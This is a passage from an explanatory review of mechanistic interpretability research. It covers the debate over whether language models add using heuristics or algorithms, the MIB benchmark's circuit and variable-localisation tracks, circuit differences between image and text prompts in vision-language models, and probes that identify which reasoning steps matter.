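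Finding heuristic neurons doesn't rule out either kind. Most of the 2024 results would look the same if a network added perfectly by working out remainders in parallel, with enough periods to identify the answer. Some of its neurons would fire for even results and others for results ending in 4, and the 2024 procedure would label them as heuristics. The order of the parallel sums wouldn't matter much, and removing the neurons that matched a particular prompt would make the network answer it incorrectly.

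The mistakes are better evidence against an algorithm. Llama 3 8B got 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong in the 2024 experiments. An exact algorithm wouldn't make these mistakes, but an inexact one might. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models compute the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, with some noise. Such a model would follow an algorithm but still make mistakes when the quantity is close to the rounding point.

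A model that uses an algorithm should handle new pairs of numbers as well as familiar ones, and any errors should follow from the procedure, for example by being off by exactly 100. With a bag of heuristics, the model should fail on some pairs that are hard to predict, and there is no reason for the heuristics to extend to larger numbers. Models reuse one mechanism for months, citations and code, which suggests a general method, but a bag of heuristics could also serve several formats. Apart from Deng and colleagues' multiplications, these studies use numbers below 1,000, all of which probably appeared in the models' training data. For a stricter test, researchers would need to control a model's training text so that they could withhold certain sums.

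The question was still open in late 2026. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares the heuristic and algorithmic accounts and finds no unified explanation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that carrying is essential to addition and difficult even for the best models, and questions whether the circuits found so far reflect what models actually do. It also says that no known work has shown that a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, uses a conventional algorithm.

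Except for the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, all this evidence comes from fairly small open models, and nearly all of it concerns answers given in a single step. That limits what follows from the 2024 suggestion that better mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. In 2026, AI systems that write out long chains of reasoning solved many open problems in mathematics. This is consistent with the 2024 finding, though the finding gave no reason to expect it. Writing out steps lets a model replace one hard calculation with several easy ones. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on multiplication from 73% to 98%. A model could compute each step with heuristics, an algorithm or both. Training models to reason at length may itself count as a "fundamental change", depending on how broadly one reads the phrase.

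## 2025 and 2026: Nikankin's work after the arithmetic paper

The studies in the arithmetic dispute used different methods and scoring, so it is hard to tell how far their results conflict. The rest of mechanistic interpretability has the same problem. In 2025, Nikankin joined a large collaboration that tried to fix it, and also led a study of images. A study of long chains of reasoning followed in 2026.

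### A common test for methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, models and scores for comparing interpretability methods. Nikankin, one of 23 authors, worked on the code and the datasets. One of the benchmark's two tracks tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find where a model stores a given variable, such as whether a sum carries a 1.

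Both tracks use four tasks: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The second track also has questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the ranking depends on a private test set.

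Most circuits in the first track consist of connections between components, known as edges. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with its activity on another prompt and checking how much of the model's preference for the right answer over the other prompt's answer remains. Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so they repeat this for sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them and calculate two scores:

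- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across all sizes. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

The benchmark needs both scores because some components make the model less likely to give the right answer. A circuit without them can do better than the full model, which improves its CPR but makes its CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues count the 2024 arithmetic paper among the studies that look for components that help the model. Such studies focus less on components that push a model towards mistakes.

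Scoring an edge exactly requires patching it and rerunning the model, which takes too long when there are very many edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model. The method that did best on average, EAP-IG-inputs, makes this estimate at several points between the two prompts and averages the results. It comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's paper on faithfulness. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, its circuits had a CMD that rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

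Exact patching of edges did not always perform best. On the John-and-Mary sentences in Qwen 2.5, it had a CMD of 0.49, while EAP-IG-inputs had 0.02. One possible reason is that the researchers were able to run it on fewer examples. Another is the usual drawback of patching one part at a time. Methods that ablate by swapping in activity from another prompt did better than those that use averages, but the benchmark's scoring also swaps activity. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

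The second track tests a method by transferring a variable from one prompt to another. For example, the sum 17 + 25 carries a 1, and 30 + 47 does not. If the method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The method's score is the share of transfers that produce the predicted answer.

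Distributed alignment search did best. It learns which directions in the activations match the variable, and training on the variable itself gives it an advantage. The researchers also tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. These features did no better than plain "neurons". The researchers use that word for the coordinates of the original vector, as Stolfo and colleagues did. For the position of the right answer to the colour questions, neurons in Gemma 2 averaged 63% across layers and autoencoder features averaged 51%.

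This result concerns variables that researchers already have in mind, so autoencoders might still help to discover unexpected ones. But the result weakens the case for always translating a network into other units before studying it. Cammarata later went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that people can understand most of a network's own neurons directly.

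No method found the carry convincingly. In Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search scored 54% on average and 65% in the best layer, and the results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods cannot detect. The failure to find one fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that their digit groups don't carry, and it counts somewhat against column addition. It has little bearing on the Clock, which needs no separate carry.

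The organisers then invited other teams to compete on the benchmark. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the existing edge scores but changed how edges were chosen from them. They dropped edges that were helpful on some samples and harmful on others, reserved a share of the circuit for helpful edges, and searched for the best combination of edges instead of adding them one by one. The gains were small and inconsistent, and the search scales poorly to larger models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported especially strong CMD scores for this entry but no clear winner among the three teams in the circuit track.

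### Why models do worse on pictures

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied vision-language models, which accept both images and text. These models often answer a question about a picture less accurately than the same question about a description in words. The researchers wrote five tasks in both forms:

- Counting: how many of a certain object appear in an image or a list of words.
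- Arithmetic: a calculation such as 56 + 14, either typed or shown in an image.
- Ordering: the colour of an object at a given place in a scene.
- Factual recall: a fact about a person or landmark, identified by name or by picture.
- Sentiment: whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

They tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. In all three, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, which a language model processes together with the vectors for the words. They divided each prompt into the data (the picture or its description), the query (the question) and the last token, where the model produces its answer.

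For each model and task, they looked for one circuit for text and one for images. The circuits consisted of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at particular positions. As in the benchmark, they estimated each component's importance from gradients. They then kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens.

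They measured overlap by dividing the number of components shared by both circuits by the number in at least one, then correcting for the overlap that random circuits would have. The average was only 18%. Overlap was almost zero at the data positions, 12% at the query and 38% at the last token. The low figure for the query is surprising because the question is worded the same in both versions.

To test whether different components still do the same job, the researchers swapped parts between the two circuits, for example by putting the query part of the image circuit into the text circuit. Swapping the query or last-token parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts lowered it to the level of randomly chosen components. The models therefore seem to process pictures and descriptions differently but handle the question and produce the answer in much the same way. The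 components that do these similar jobs are mostly different in the two circuits, whereas Naganna and colleagues found neurons that were shared across symbols, words and code.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the data positions are the main source of the accuracy gap. The swaps alone don't establish this, because a model might need different components for images even if it read them perfectly. The researchers' attempt to fix the problem is a more direct test.

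They had noticed that the vectors for a picture gradually come to resemble the vectors for the matching description as they pass through the layers. But the resemblance becomes strong only in the later layers. By then, attention heads have already copied information from the picture to the question and the last token. The repair, called back-patching, makes the later vectors available sooner:

1. Run the model on the picture and question, and save the vectors at the image positions in a layer from the second half of the model.
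2. Run the same prompt again from the start.
3. At a layer in the first half, replace the vectors at the image positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue, so that attention heads in the following layers read the more text-like vectors.

The method needs no training, only a second run of the model. The researchers tried many pairs of layers, sometimes moving three or five neighbouring layers together, and reported the best choice for each case. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains were uneven, with Pixtral improving by 17.8 points on sentiment and Qwen2-VL by only 0.3 on factual recall.

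Some of this gain could come from the extra computation, or from picking the best of many layer pairs. To check, the researchers applied the same procedure to the text prompts and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models were already better at the text versions and had less room to improve. About two thirds of the gap remains unexplained. The researchers suspect that for factual recall, the models may need to do more work at the query positions to identify the person or landmark.

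### Which steps of a reasoning chain matter

The circuits in these studies produce one-word answers. In April 2026, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues turned to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They asked which steps of its written reasoning a model needs, and whether its activations show this better than the text does.

The researchers used five open models: GPT-OSS-20B, three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and OLMo-3-7B-Think. The problems came from HARP and MATH-500, two collections of difficult mathematics questions. They kept only problems that a model solved with a reasoning chain but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without one. They split each chain into steps of about a sentence, removed steps that simply gave the answer away, and cut everything after the point where the model could already answer.

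A step counts as important if the model can't do without it. The researchers looked for the shortest set of steps that met two conditions. First, the model had to reach the right answer from those steps in at least four of five attempts. Second, the shortened chain, T, had to be something the model might plausibly write. They measured this as

A(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(o))/(PPL(a) − PPL(o))

PPL is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. The letter o stands for the original chain and a for the bare answer. If the perplexities are 2 for the original chain, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for the shortened chain, A is 0.8, which is just enough to pass. Without this condition, a single sentence stating the answer would count as a perfect chain of reasoning.

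Trying every combination of steps would take too long, so the researchers removed steps one at a time and kept each removal that left both conditions intact. The result depends on the order of removal, so they compared three orders. For the activation-based order, they used gradients to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, and started with the steps that had little influence on the answer. For the text-based order, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to do the same by reading the chain. The third order was random. The table shows the average percentage of steps that remained, so lower is better.

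| Model | HARP: random | HARP: text | HARP: activations | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: text | MATH-500: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.2 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.7 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 29.2 | 41.4 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 32.1 | 40.7 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 24.1 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 18.0 |

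In most cases, at least two thirds of the steps could be removed. The paper says that the activation-based method consistently gives the shortest chains, but it did so in only nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was OLMo-3 on HARP, where random removal left 24.1% of the steps and the activation-based method left 26.3%. In the other nine, the activation-based method beat random removal by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, so most of the shortening comes from testing the removals rather than from the order of removal. Gemini's ranking did worse than a random order every time.

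The researchers then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. Each probe received the activations at one step, averaged over the step's tokens and taken from all layers. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini, given the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The activations at a step contain nothing from later steps, so the information about whether the step will matter is present before the model writes the rest of the chain.

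The gap between 80% and 60% overstates the advantage of activations. The probes were trained on labelled steps, whereas Gemini judged without training. Trained text classifiers scored between the two. The labels for the main test came from the activation-based method, although the researchers repeated the test with other labels. They also left out steps that the one-by-one stage removed, which probably made the two groups easier to separate.

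Another result changes what "know" means in the paper's title. When a second model read a chain that the first had written, a probe on the second model's activations predicted the first model's important steps about as well as a probe on the first model's own activations. The second model had only the text, so the text does contain the information, but a strong model has to process the whole chain before the information is easy to extract. Without the preceding steps, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points.

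As with any probe, the results don't show that the models use this information when they reason. The researchers also tried to interpret the probes with tools such as the logit lens but found nothing, and their attempt to sort the important steps by function was inconclusive. The study covers only mathematics. It identifies which steps matter but not how a model carries them out, so it doesn't show whether the calculations inside a step rely on heuristics or an algorithm.

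### Longer tasks and larger models

The abstract of Nikankin's MIT CSAIL talk, *Model circuits interpretability, and the road to scale it up*, describes ongoing work to extend circuit analysis to complex tasks with long answers and prompts that don't follow a template, with the aim of "decomposing real-world model behaviors". In the image study, the researchers had to discard prompts that didn't fit a fixed pattern, because their circuits depend on each position holding the same kind of token in every prompt.

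Belinkov (2025) described the same limitation in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a talk published in November 2025. He said that interpretability had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, and took a lot of work. It had not been able to address the silly mistakes that language models still made, such as saying that half a decade is 2.5 years. He also suggested, only as an idea to consider, that the bag of heuristics might reveal something about language models beyond arithmetic. To scale up interpretability, he called for better algorithms and evaluation, and for automation, including AI agents that do interpretability research.

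Belinkov's group soon tried interpretability agents in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), building a system that explains what the components of a circuit do. Its explanations looked competitive with those of human experts on six published circuits, but the researchers found that matching published explanations is a flawed test of such a system. They proposed checking instead whether components said to have similar roles can replace one another in the model.

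In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved from seeking a full account of how models work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
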